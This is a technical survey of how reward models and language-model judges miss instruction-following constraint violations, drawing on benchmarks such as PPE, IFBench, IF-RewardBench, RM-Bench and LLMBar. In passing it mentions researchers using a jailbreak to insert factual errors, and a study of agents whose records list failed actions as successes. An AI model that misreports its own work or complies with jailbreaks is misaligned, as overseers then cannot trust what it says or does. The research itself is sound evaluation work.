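PPE is more precise. Its 2,560 IFEval pairs would give a margin of error of two points if they were independent, but they come in groups of five from the same prompt. If the five pairs in a group were no more informative than one, the margin would be about four points, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's score of 54% might be no better than guessing. INF-ORM's 53.8% on the 264 single-violation pairs of IFBench might also be no better than guessing, because the margin there is six points. ArmoRM's 59.5% on those pairs is better than chance, though its lead over INF-ORM could be due to chance.

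### Wrong labels

Some of a judge's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a judge whose true pairwise accuracy is p will seem to score

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

IFBench is the most at risk of labeling errors, because GPT-4o supplied its labels without human review. The reward model INF-ORM agrees with 61% of those labels. If INF-ORM's true accuracy on IFBench were 95%, as on the first RewardBench, about 38% of the labels would have to be wrong.

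An error rate of 38% is too high. When Wen and colleagues ran newer judges on IFBench, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 80.2% of the labels, which no judge could be expected to do if 38% of them were randomly wrong. This result suggests an error rate of about 20% at most. At that rate, a judge with a true accuracy of 95% would still score about 77%, so labeling errors explain at most about half of INF-ORM's 34-point fall on IFBench. The estimate assumes that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o do not make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes would inflate their agreement.

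Precise IF and PPE avoid most of this problem because programs supply their labels. Gemini 3 Flash scores 79.4% on the Precise IF prompts, choosing among four answers. Most of the items therefore have a correct answer that a judge can find, and a score near 42% is due more to the reward models than to defects in the items.

IF-RewardBench has the most careful labels for constraints that a program cannot check. Two annotators working independently agreed on 92% of the initial judgments. Because 75% of the constraints were met, two careless annotators who nearly always answered "met" would also agree most of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.67 in the first round and 0.87 in a later check of the judgments. Measured in the same unit, reward models score lower on IF-RewardBench than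 on Precise IF, whereas one would expect them to score higher if bad labels were the main cause of low scores.

### How good a baseline is the first RewardBench?

The sceptic's best argument concerns the high general-preference scores from which the fall is measured. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 leading open reward models on the first RewardBench and a set of newer tests. Over the whole range, models that did better on the first RewardBench also tended to do better on the newer tests. But as scores on the first RewardBench rose from about 80% to above 90%, scores on the newer tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

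In the team's results, a model that scores almost ten points higher than another on the first RewardBench can still do worse on newer tests. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scores 84.7% on the first RewardBench and averages 64.6% over six newer tests. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4% on the first RewardBench but averages only 60.1% on the newer tests. On PPE's human votes, it scores 52.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

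Part of the reason may be that the leading models are so similar. Of the top 20 on the first RewardBench, 16 share a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. Many could have learned the same patterns that happen to suit that benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they take as a sign that the field may have adapted to the first version.

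INF-ORM scores well below its 95% even on tests where constraints play no special role. It gets 75.4% on RM-Bench, which uses pairs with small differences such as one wrong word, and 70.2% on JudgeBench, which uses hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Both tests use pairs, so the scores need no conversion, and they are only four to nine points above its estimated 66% on Precise IF. It gets 64.2% on the PPE votes, but even a combination of several strong language models agrees with only 68.6% of the voters' choices.

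PPE provides a better baseline for constraints than any of these, because Frick and colleagues built all five of its correctness parts in the same way, with natural errors and a single author for each pair. The average scores of the nine reward models are:

| Part of PPE | What the answer must get right | Average pairwise accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 70 |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 66 |
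| IFEval | checkable constraints | 60 |
| MBPP-Plus | short programs | 58 |
| GPQA | very difficult science | 56 |

The four parts of PPE without constraints average 62 to 63%, only about two points above IFEval. Taken at face value, this means that most of the fall from above 90% to about 60% comes from comparing two answers by the same model, only one of which is correct, whether or not the prompt contains constraints. RewardBench 2 suggests a larger disadvantage for constraints, with INF-ORM scoring 19 points lower on Precise IF than on Math in the same unit. But Math and Precise IF differ in more than their subject, and PPE has stricter controls. However, the PPE figures cover nine reward models from 2024, and the average hides wide differences in programming, where scores range from 44% to 74%. All nine score between 54% and 64% on IFEval, so none of them judged constraints well.

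## Do judges notice when a constraint is broken?

To get the bread example right, a judge first has to find the constraint, which takes up only the last five words of the prompt. Then it has to check both answers against it, which means spotting the u in "out". Finally, it has to base the score on that check, so that the polished answer loses even though it explains more. A mistake at any step can lead to the same wrong verdict, so scores on Precise IF or PPE don't show which step failed.

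Some experiments nearly isolate a single step. For example, if researchers give the judge a list of the constraints, it no longer has to find them, so any remaining mistakes must come from checking whether the response follows them.

### Checking a list of constraints

Wen and colleagues ran this experiment, which they call constraint assessment, on IF-RewardBench. The judge receives the instruction, one answer and the full list of constraints, and marks whether the answer follows each constraint. They tested fourteen general language models and people who had not worked on the labels. They could not test dedicated reward models, because those only judge whole answers.

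The answers follow 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge could be right most of the time without finding a single violation. The researchers therefore report two F1 scores, one for "followed" and one for "broken". The F1 for "broken" combines precision, the share of the judge's complaints that are justified, with recall, the share of real violations that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

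If a judge catches half of the violations, and half of the violations it reports are real, its F1 is 0.5. The F1 for "followed" is calculated the same way, using the constraints that the answer follows instead of the violations.

On "followed", people score 0.923, Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.909 and Qwen 2.5 72B scores 0.840. These figures look close to perfect, but a judge that answered "followed" every time, without reading anything, would have a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 1, and its F1 would be

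2 × 0.746 × 1 / (0.746 + 1) ≈ 0.85

This baseline is approximate because Wen and colleagues average F1 scores computed separately for each instruction. Even so, Qwen 2.5 72B does no better on this measure than a judge that approves everything. The scores on "broken" are much further apart, at 0.744 for people, 0.681 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

Together, the two F1 scores give a rough idea of how many violations each judge catches. Let x be the share of all constraints that are broken and that the judge marks as broken, and let y be the share that the answer follows but the judge marks as broken. Then

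F1 for "broken" = 2x / (0.254 + x + y)

F1 for "followed" = 2(0.746 − y) / (1.746 − x − y)

For Qwen 2.5 72B, the solution is x = 0.044 and y = 0.054. It catches about 0.044 / 0.254, or 17%, of the violations, and fewer than half of the violations it flags are real. The last two columns of the table give these estimates for several judges. The estimates pool all the constraints, so they could be off by several points.

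| Judge | F1, "followed" | F1, "broken" | Violations caught (estimate) | Complaints justified (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 68% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 54% | 76% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 43% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 25% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 17% | 45% |
| *Always "followed"* | *about 0.85* | *0* | *0%* | *–* |

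All of these judges are too lenient. An estimated 25% of the constraints are broken, but Gemini 3 Pro marks only 19% as broken and Qwen 2.5 72B only 10%. People also miss about a third of the violations, so some of the labels must be debatable. But the gap between people and the weaker models is far too large for debatable labels to explain.

More recent judges are lenient too. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 653 constraints from 141 instructions. One instruction is to write two grammatical sentences without the letter e. The answer is two grammatical sentences, but it contains "near", "lone" and "tree". The judge is given the ban on the letter e as a separate item in a list, so it doesn't have to find the constraint in the prompt or weigh the violation against other qualities.

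Human annotators marked 555 of the 653 constraints as satisfied, 33 as partly satisfied and 65 as violated. A judge that called every constraint satisfied would therefore be right for 85.0% of them. The researchers ran some judges both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its verdict. Only three of the 11 runs beat 85.0%, and the best, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%.

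The tested judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64 on macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. A judge that always says "yes" would score about 0.31, so the tested judges did learn something from reading the answers. But their F1 was high for satisfied constraints, lower for violated ones and lowest for partly satisfied ones. Most judges marked partly satisfied constraints as satisfied more often than as partly satisfied. The prompt had told the judges to be strict and not to reward fluency or style when an answer violates a constraint.

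### Which constraints are hardest to check?

Language models process text as tokens, which often span several letters, so a judge may have trouble counting letters or words. If this were the main reason judges miss violations, they should do worst on constraints that involve numbers.

Wen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Judges generally did better on numerical constraints, such as a word limit, and on format constraints, such as bullet points or JSON. They had most trouble with style, such as writing like a magical realist, and with situation, such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 when a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the labels and 1 when they match perfectly, and which accounts for answers breaking some types of constraint more often than others. The gap between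 judges and people was also largest for style and situation, so vague labels probably don't fully explain the difficulty. The researchers suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may be too crude for these two types.

Judges also struggled when constraints depended on one another. A selection constraint applies only under a condition, as in "describe the painting in English if it contains an animal, otherwise in Chinese". The judge must first determine whether the painting contains an animal, and if it gets that wrong, it checks the wrong constraint. Chains of tasks, each with its own requirements, were similarly difficult.

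These results are evidence against the idea that judges fail only because they cannot count. They do not explain the low scores on Precise IF and PPE, because those tests contain only checkable constraints. Wen and colleagues' numerical constraints also include some that are easy to check, such as a request for two different solutions.

Counting is a known weakness of language models, especially small ones. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models counted letters with about 33% accuracy, which is what guessing would give in that test. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word. Larger models do better, but *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the leading models of the time could reliably count one word in a paragraph and did considerably worse when they had to count several words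 at once. A later survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), lists robust counting as still unsolved despite special training and prompting methods.

The error can arise after the model has computed the correct count. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters how often a word appeared in a list, and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the count from the models' internal states. The probes recovered the correct count almost perfectly, even in the layers where the wrong answer formed. One component, about 85% to 93% of the way through the network, replaced the correct count with a fixed wrong one. When Venkatesh disabled that component, the wrong output changed.

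Several reward models, such as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, come from the same model families and are about the same size. But to turn a language model into a scalar reward model, developers replace its output layer and train it further, so the same late error may not persist. Many checks also require no counting. For example, a judge needs to find only one u to detect a violation of a ban on that letter.

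### Reasoning and majority votes

If checking takes several steps, a judge that writes those steps down should do better. Wen and colleagues tested this by switching off the reasoning mode of two models. When GLM-4.6 had the list of constraints, its Kendall's tau for ranking the answers fell by about a third, from 0.422 to 0.284. Without the list, tau fell only from 0.270 to 0.253. Qwen 3 32B's tau fell less with the list, from 0.285 to 0.253, and without it from 0.129 to 0.106.

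GLM-4.6 gained far more from reasoning when it had a list of what to check. A judge that overlooks a word limit will not count the words, however long it reasons. This may be one reason the reward models that write out their reasoning did so poorly on IF-RewardBench, where they judged whole answers without such a list.

Scalar reward models write no reasoning, which puts them at a disadvantage. But even without its reasoning mode, GLM-4.6 scored 0.253 on whole answers, nearly twice the 0.133 of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best dedicated reward model. The comparison is imperfect because GLM-4.6 is much larger, saw two answers at a time and could still write a short explanation. Still, it suggests that the lack of long reasoning isn't the only cause of reward models' low scores.

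In the tests by Lee and colleagues, reasoning brought smaller gains, raising macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 for all four models tested both with and without it. It did not always make the verdicts more consistent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same answers five times, its verdict changed at least once on 3% of constraints without reasoning and on 14% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning lowered the figure slightly, from 5.7% to 5.2%.

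If a judge's verdict changes between runs, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, and a majority vote can correct many such mistakes. Wen and colleagues asked each judge for up to nine independent verdicts and took the most common one. With the list, GLM-4.6's score rose from 0.422 to 0.484 with five votes, stayed there with seven and slipped to 0.480 with nine. Qwen 3 32B's score rose only from 0.285 to 0.298. Both remained well below the human score of 0.755, so the judges repeat most of their mistakes across runs, and a vote cannot correct a violation that a judge misses nearly every time.

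### Finding the constraints in the prompt

Comparing judges' results with and without the list of constraints gives an estimate of how much trouble they have finding constraints. Wen and colleagues ran both of their tests on 12 general language models. In the overall assessment, the models had no list and compared whole answers in pairs. All 12 had a higher average tau with the list. GLM-4.6, for example, scored 0.422 with it and 0.270 without.

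The averages hide large differences between kinds of instruction. The table gives tau for five of the 12 judges, first with the list and then without it.

| Judge | Single prompts | Longer conversations | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 | 0.572 / 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 | 0.519 / 0.456 |
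| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 | 0.422 / 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 | 0.395 / 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.202 / 0.098 | 0.214 / 0.127 | 0.296 / −0.062 | 0.238 / 0.054 |

On single prompts, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without the list, and GPT-5 mini did equally well with or without it. These judges can evidently find most constraints when the whole request is in one prompt. In longer conversations, where the user may have set a rule several messages earlier, all five judges did better with the list.

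The difference on system prompts has another cause. When the system prompt and the user conflict, as in many of the IHEval instructions, the list includes only the constraints that take priority. Without the list, GLM-4.6 has a tau of −0.568 on the IHEval instructions. Removing these instructions raises its tau on system prompts without the list from 0.189 to about 0.38, close to the 0.409 it scores with the list on the full set. So confusion about whose instructions take priority probably explains much of GLM-4.6's gap on system prompts.

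Longer conversations give cleaner evidence that judges overlook constraints, but the tests with and without a list of constraints differ in more than the list. With the list, the judge sees one answer at a time, and the score is the share of constraints it marks as followed. Without the list, the judge can compare two answers directly and may also be swayed by how well they are written, although the prompt told it to prioritize following instructions. Some of the gap between the tests may therefore come from how judges weigh violations they notice.

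The list did not help much with picking a single best answer. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with 300 new instructions, each judge chose the best of eight answers, once with a list and once without. GLM-4.6 chose answers that followed 81.7% of their constraints on average with the list and 83.7% without it. Eight of the 12 general language models in this experiment did slightly better without the list. Ties may be part of the reason, because a score based on four or five yes-or-no verdicts produces many of them. When a judge gave several answers the same top score, the researchers averaged the quality of those answers.

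A list helps stronger judges less. On average, it raised tau by 0.059 for Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.184 for Llama 3.3 70B. In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) combined 25 language models with 15 evaluation methods and similarly found that weaker models benefited more from better methods. Even with the list, however, Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.238, less than half of what Gemini 3 Flash scored without one.

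### Noticing a violation without lowering the score

Some judges describe a violation in their explanation and then ignore it in the verdict. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found such cases by editing answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a good answer to each prompt and then a damaged copy of it, and people checked that each copy deserved a lower score. In 379 of the copies, the damage was a failure to follow the instruction, such as doing less than the prompt asked, ignoring the required format or putting steps in the wrong order.

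The judges often failed to penalize copies that broke an instruction. When GPT-4 Turbo scored one answer at a time, it gave 57% to 80% of these copies the same score as the original, depending on the judging prompt. When it compared the two versions side by side, it failed to choose the original in 59% to 83% of cases. These failures include ties, so the figures are not comparable with the pairwise accuracies of other tests. GPT-4 Turbo did better on copies with faulty reasoning, such as a wrong calculation, failing in 27% to 41% of side-by-side comparisons.

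The researchers then examined cases in which the original and the damaged copy had received equal scores. They used another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to check the judge's explanations for any mention of an error. Some explanations identified the damage even though the judge had not lowered the score. Counting these cases as successes improved the results only slightly, and most of the damage remained undetected.

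For these judges, failing to notice a broken constraint was a bigger problem than failing to act on one they had noticed. The result is more than two years old, and GPT-3.5 Turbo may have missed some mentions of violations. A judge can also notice a violation without writing about it. Still, the experiment is useful because the original and the copy are so similar that the judge has little reason to prefer the copy for its polish.

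In one item described by Wen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, a newer judge, found and checked the constraints correctly but based its verdict on the wrong ones. The system prompt required three bullet points marked with asterisks, four sections and at least two words in capitals. The user then asked for five bullet points marked with dashes, two sections and no words in capitals. The judge correctly listed all of these conflicts and rated one answer as fully compliant with the system prompt. It then chose the other answer on the grounds that the user's latest request was more relevant.

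### What happens inside a scalar reward model?

None of these methods shows how a scalar reward model checks constraints, because the model outputs only a single score, without an explanation or separate verdicts. If it scores the polished bread answer 2.0 and the plain one 1.0, it may have failed to detect the u, or it may have detected the u and still scored the polished answer higher for its fuller explanation.

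A minimal edit would help to tell these cases apart. The plain answer begins "Yeast in the mix gives off gas". Changing "off" to "out" breaks the rule but keeps the meaning and the word count the same. If the score falls, the reward model may have reacted to the violation, or it may just score "gives off" higher. A researcher could test the second possibility by scoring the same two answers under the prompt "Why does bread rise?", without the rule. A fall that appears only when the rule is in the prompt would be good evidence that the model detected the violation. Repeating this over hundreds of prompts and several types of constraint would show much more clearly than an ordinary benchmark whether the model detects violations.

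This experiment seems to be missing from the literature, although researchers already have the tools for it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method in which a language model rewrites an answer to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible. The study used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, a small scalar reward model, and had two other models grade how well the rewrites of 50 answer pairs preserved the rest of the text. The same method could add or remove a constraint violation.

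*DynaCF* (2026) describes the reverse edit, which changes superficial features of a good answer while keeping its content, and measures how strongly the reward model reacts. To check that the content is preserved, it discards edited answers that share too few tokens with the original. This check would not be enough for a study of constraints, because replacing "off" with "out" changes almost none of the tokens but makes a correct answer wrong.

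Minimal edits show whether the score changes, but if it doesn't, researchers still have to look inside the model to find out whether it detected the violation. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines the internal states of scalar reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, using sparse autoencoders to break those states down into features that may be easier to interpret. However, its experiments on reversed preferences start with pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and alter the text until the ranking changes, so they don't cover pairs that the model ranks incorrectly from the start, like those behind the low scores on Precise IF.

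Probes on related models suggest that a score can leave out information present in the model's internal states. *Claim Laundering* (2026) studies models that help software agents decide what to do next. Like a scalar reward model, each is a language model with an added layer that outputs a score. The score should be low when the agent's last action failed, even if the agent's record lists it as a success. In a simulated online shop, the score separated successful actions from failed ones at 0.53 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a probe on the internal states reached 1.00.

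Language models that answer questions can show the same pattern with constraints. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) compares questions that have a constraint with versions that remove it. A probe distinguished the two 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B, but the part of the model that produces the decision made little use of this information.

Probe results can also look better than they are. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal states predict which ingredients it will leave out of a dish. Every probe beat the 65% baseline of always giving the most common answer. But some ingredients are much easier to predict than others, whatever the dish. Once the comparison accounted for this, only a modest signal remained, in certain layers and for a minority of the ingredients.

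Even a very accurate probe on a reward model would show only that the model's internal state contains information about the violation, and the score might not depend on that information. To find out, researchers would have to alter the part of the internal state that encodes the violation and see whether the score changes, much as Venkatesh disabled the component that overwrote the count.

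## Do reward models prefer polish to compliance?

A reward model could also detect a broken constraint but give it little weight. Its benchmark accuracy may then be the same as if it had missed the violation.

### Two causes of the same score

A toy model makes the problem clearer. Suppose a reward model scores every answer by

reward = quality + 0.3 × compliance

Compliance is 1 if the answer keeps the constraint and 0 if it breaks it. Quality is everything else that affects the score, including detail, tone, formatting and random noise. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.3 means a 57% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, so compliance gives an answer a small advantage under this reward model.

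Now take many pairs, each with one answer that keeps the constraint and one that breaks it. Suppose the difference in quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7. If that difference averages zero, the compliant answer wins in

Φ(0.3 / 0.7) = 67%

of pairs. If the other answer is more polished by 0.5 on average, the share falls to Φ((0.3 − 0.5) / 0.7), or 39%. This reward model notices every violation and still does worse than guessing. A reward model that never notices the constraint gets 50% in the first case and 24% in the second.

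A very different judge, which detects only a third of the violations but always rejects an answer when it detects one, can also score 67% in the first case. It gets that third of the pairs right and half of the rest by chance, for a total of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 67%. INF-ORM's score on Precise IF converts to about 66% of pairs, so either description could fit INF-ORM.

Results on IFBench are similarly ambiguous. Peng and colleagues found that ArmoRM's accuracy rises from 59.5% with one broken constraint to 66.2% with two and 72.3% with three or more. If ArmoRM detected every violation and subtracted the same small amount for each, its accuracy with one violation would imply 68% for two and 76% for three. If it detected each violation with a fixed probability and rejected the answer whenever it detected one, the figures would be 67% and 73%. With only 133 pairs for two violations and 47 for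 three or more, the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Neither explanation fits INF-ORM, which scores 69.2% on two violations where both predict about 57%, perhaps because answers with more violations also have other faults.

Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a reward model detects constraint violations poorly or gives them little weight. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to vary the difference in quality and measure how accuracy changes. The table shows the toy model's predictions for three judges, as percentages of pairs.

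| Quality of the answer that breaks the constraint | Notices every violation, weight 0.3 | Notices a third, always rejects | Never notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical (standard deviation 0.1) | 100 | 67 | 50 |
| Equal on average (standard deviation 0.7) | 67 | 67 | 50 |
| Better by 0.5 on average | 39 | 49 | 24 |
| Better by 2 on average | 1 | 33 | 0 |

The first row is the most useful. When two answers are nearly identical apart from the violation, even a small weight on compliance decides the comparison, so a judge that detects violations should be right almost every time. Changing "off" to "out" in the bread answer creates such a pair. In the last row, the violating answer is so polished that it wins when compliance has only a small weight, but it still loses if the judge always rejects the violations it detects.

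Another test is to delete the constraint from the prompt and rescore the same two answers. If the judge detects every violation but gives it a weight of 0.3, the compliant answer's lead should shrink by 0.3 in every pair. If it detects only a third of the violations, the lead should shrink a lot in those pairs and stay the same in the rest. The average change could be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to look at individual pairs.

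### When style favors the wrong answer

The best evidence that style can outweigh a fault that a reward model can detect comes from a study of factual errors. For the chat portion of *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer prompts from AlpacaEval. They then inserted factual errors into the answers with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Human annotators checked that the original answers were correct and that the altered ones contained an error.

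Each answer comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as bold type and lists. Pairing right and wrong answers across these styles gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the normal setting, both answers have the same style. In the hard setting, the wrong answer is more detailed or more formatted than the right one, such as a detailed answer with an error paired with a correct summary. The chat part has 129 prompts.

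In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gives a score of 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a final clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its score to 4.66. The clause contains almost no information, yet it changes the score far more than the error does.

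Peng and colleagues later ran other judges on the chat part. INF-ORM picks the correct answer in 77.5% of pairs when the styles match but only 25.1% when the wrong answer has the richer style. ArmoRM's accuracy falls from 76.7% to 34.6%. The two lower scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, even allowing for the small number of prompts.

The toy model lets us roughly compare the weights of correctness and style. If differences in quality follow a bell curve of the same width in both settings, the first accuracy shows how much correctness adds to the score, and the drop from the first accuracy to the second shows how much the richer style adds. The last two columns of the table give both amounts in standard deviations of the quality difference.

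| Judge | Same style (%) | Wrong answer has richer style (%) | Weight of correctness | Weight of richer style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 77.5 | 25.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.7 | 34.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 82.7 | 35.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 72.6 | 19.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| o3-mini | 76.0 | 38.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 50.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

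INF-ORM weights richer style almost twice as heavily as correctness. Even DeepSeek-R1, the best of these judges on the hard pairs, weights the two about equally. These weights would differ for other styles, because the contrast here, between a 40-token summary and a 400-token answer, is extreme.

Many models prefer the richer style, but not all do. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 models on all of RM-Bench, which also covers mathematics, programming and safety. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% when the right answer had the richer style and 46.6% when the wrong one did. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% and 69.4% in the same two cases, so it seems to prefer plainer answers.

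This shows that a reward model can often tell a right answer from a wrong one and still choose the wrong one for its style, which could also happen with constraints. But in most tests of constraints, style favors the wrong answer much less. One language model writes all the answers to a prompt, and their length hardly predicts the winner. These tests resemble RM-Bench's normal setting, where INF-ORM scores 77.5%, but it scores 53.8% on IFBench pairs with a single violation.

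So style differences cannot explain most of INF-ORM's low score on IFBench. The reward model is less sensitive to a broken constraint than to a factual error even when neither answer has a clear advantage in style. Some of this gap may exist because Liu, Yao and colleagues inserted their errors deliberately, while the violations in IFBench occurred naturally.

Style should matter more for constraints that force an answer to be short or plain, such as a word limit or a ban on lists. An answer that breaks these rules is longer or more heavily formatted, and many reward models score such answers higher. With a minimum length, the same bias favors the compliant answer, which tends to be longer. If a preference for polish were the main problem, reward models should do much worse on maximum lengths than on minimum lengths. Researchers could check this by splitting existing benchmark scores by type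 of constraint.

### Length and formatting

Length is the best-known feature that reward models overvalue. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the Skywork team's 80,000 preference pairs and compared its scores with the lengths of the answers in RM-Bench. The correlation was 0.533, so length alone could predict about 28% of the variation in scores.

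The training data did not favor long answers overall. Prompts with their chosen answers averaged 623 tokens, compared with 707 for the same prompts with their rejected answers. The researchers conclude that ordinary training on comparisons tends to pick up simple patterns of this kind. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that the same human feedback is open to several interpretations and that reward models may learn a superficial one.

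A correlation of 0.533 does not prove that the reward model overvalues length. Longer answers in RM-Bench often contain more information, and part of their score may be a fair reward for it. The correlation also includes differences between prompts, such as long answers to programming questions and short refusals of harmful requests.

Li and colleagues then tried to remove the preference. While training the reward model, they used a small additional network to predict from its internal states which answer in a pair was longer, and discouraged internal states that made this prediction possible. The correlation with length fell to 0.468, the lowest among the methods they compared, but most of it remained.

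Their experiment on formatting is better controlled. They started with 71,600 ordinary preference pairs and added a small number of biased ones. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the chosen answer differed from the rejected one only in its bold text. In another 1.4%, an answer formatted as a list was chosen without good reason. The resulting reward model preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. A model trained without the biased pairs preferred them 49.0% and 52.5% of the time.

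About 2% of the data was therefore enough to create a strong preference for formatting. This is probably because the answers in the bold pairs differ only in bold type, so the reward model can reduce its loss on them only by rewarding bold type. The answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, so the label gives much less information about any one of them. The experiment does not show that widely used reward models favor bold type this much, because the researchers added the bias themselves.

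Some superficial cues have a smaller effect. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the start of some training answers, more often chosen ones than rejected ones. In one setup, the manipulation covered 40% of the training answers, and 70% of the added sentences went to chosen answers. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was then 84.4% on normal test pairs and 82.6% when the rejected test answers began with the sentence.

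The most relevant result for constraints comes from training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with different reward models. The language model scored 70.1% on IFEval after training with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and 78.0% after training with the reward model that had the weaker preference for length. With another starting model, the scores were 45.1% and 52.3%, respectively.

This is some evidence that a preference for length competes with compliance, because reducing that preference improved compliance. But simply subtracting points for long answers lowered the IFEval score to 65.5%, perhaps because some constraints require a minimum length. The new training method may also have improved the reward model in ways mostly unrelated to length. Li and colleagues did not test whether the reward model picks compliant answers more often on a benchmark such as Precise IF.

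### Fluent answers to the wrong request

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested the conflict between polish and compliance with LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the answer that doesn't follow the instruction is often superficially better. For 134 of these, a weak model answered the actual instruction, and the other answer was a better-written response to a similar but different instruction.

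The researchers mainly kept pairs that misled ChatGPT and checked them by hand. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels. Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon all did worse than guessing on the adversarial pairs, though for ChatGPT this is partly because the pairs were chosen for misleading it. GPT-4, the best judge, got 93.5% on the ordinary pairs and 73.1% on the adversarial ones.

Zeng and colleagues added a few general rules to GPT-4's prompt, including one telling it to put honest execution of the instruction first. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.8% on the adversarial pairs, and from 64.2% to 78.7% on the 134 pairs with a similar instruction. The rules did not reveal what was wrong with any answer, so at least some of GPT-4's mistakes probably came from giving compliance too little weight. The rules may also have made it read the instruction more carefully, in which case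 part of the gain came from noticing more violations.

Additional help made less difference. With the same rules, GPT-4 reached 82.8% accuracy when it first wrote its own answer and a list of criteria for each instruction. Writing out its reasoning before the verdict lowered accuracy to 76.6%. GPT-4 still misjudged about a fifth of the adversarial pairs whatever the prompt, and the experiment does not show why.

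Reward models have since become much better at this kind of test. A reward model that always favored polish over compliance could not match INF-ORM's high score on Focus, because the wrong answers on Focus are fluent.

But answering a different question is a much larger fault than using a banned letter. In the toy model, INF-ORM's Focus score, which is equivalent to ranking 96% of pairs correctly, requires a weight of about 1.2, while its Precise IF score requires about 0.3. Reward models can therefore give a lot of weight to whether an answer is on topic and very little to whether it follows the constraints attached to the request.

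### The same answers under different prompts

The most direct way to test whether a judge takes the prompt into account is to keep the answers fixed and change the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) applies this test to style. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each making a different answer the right one.

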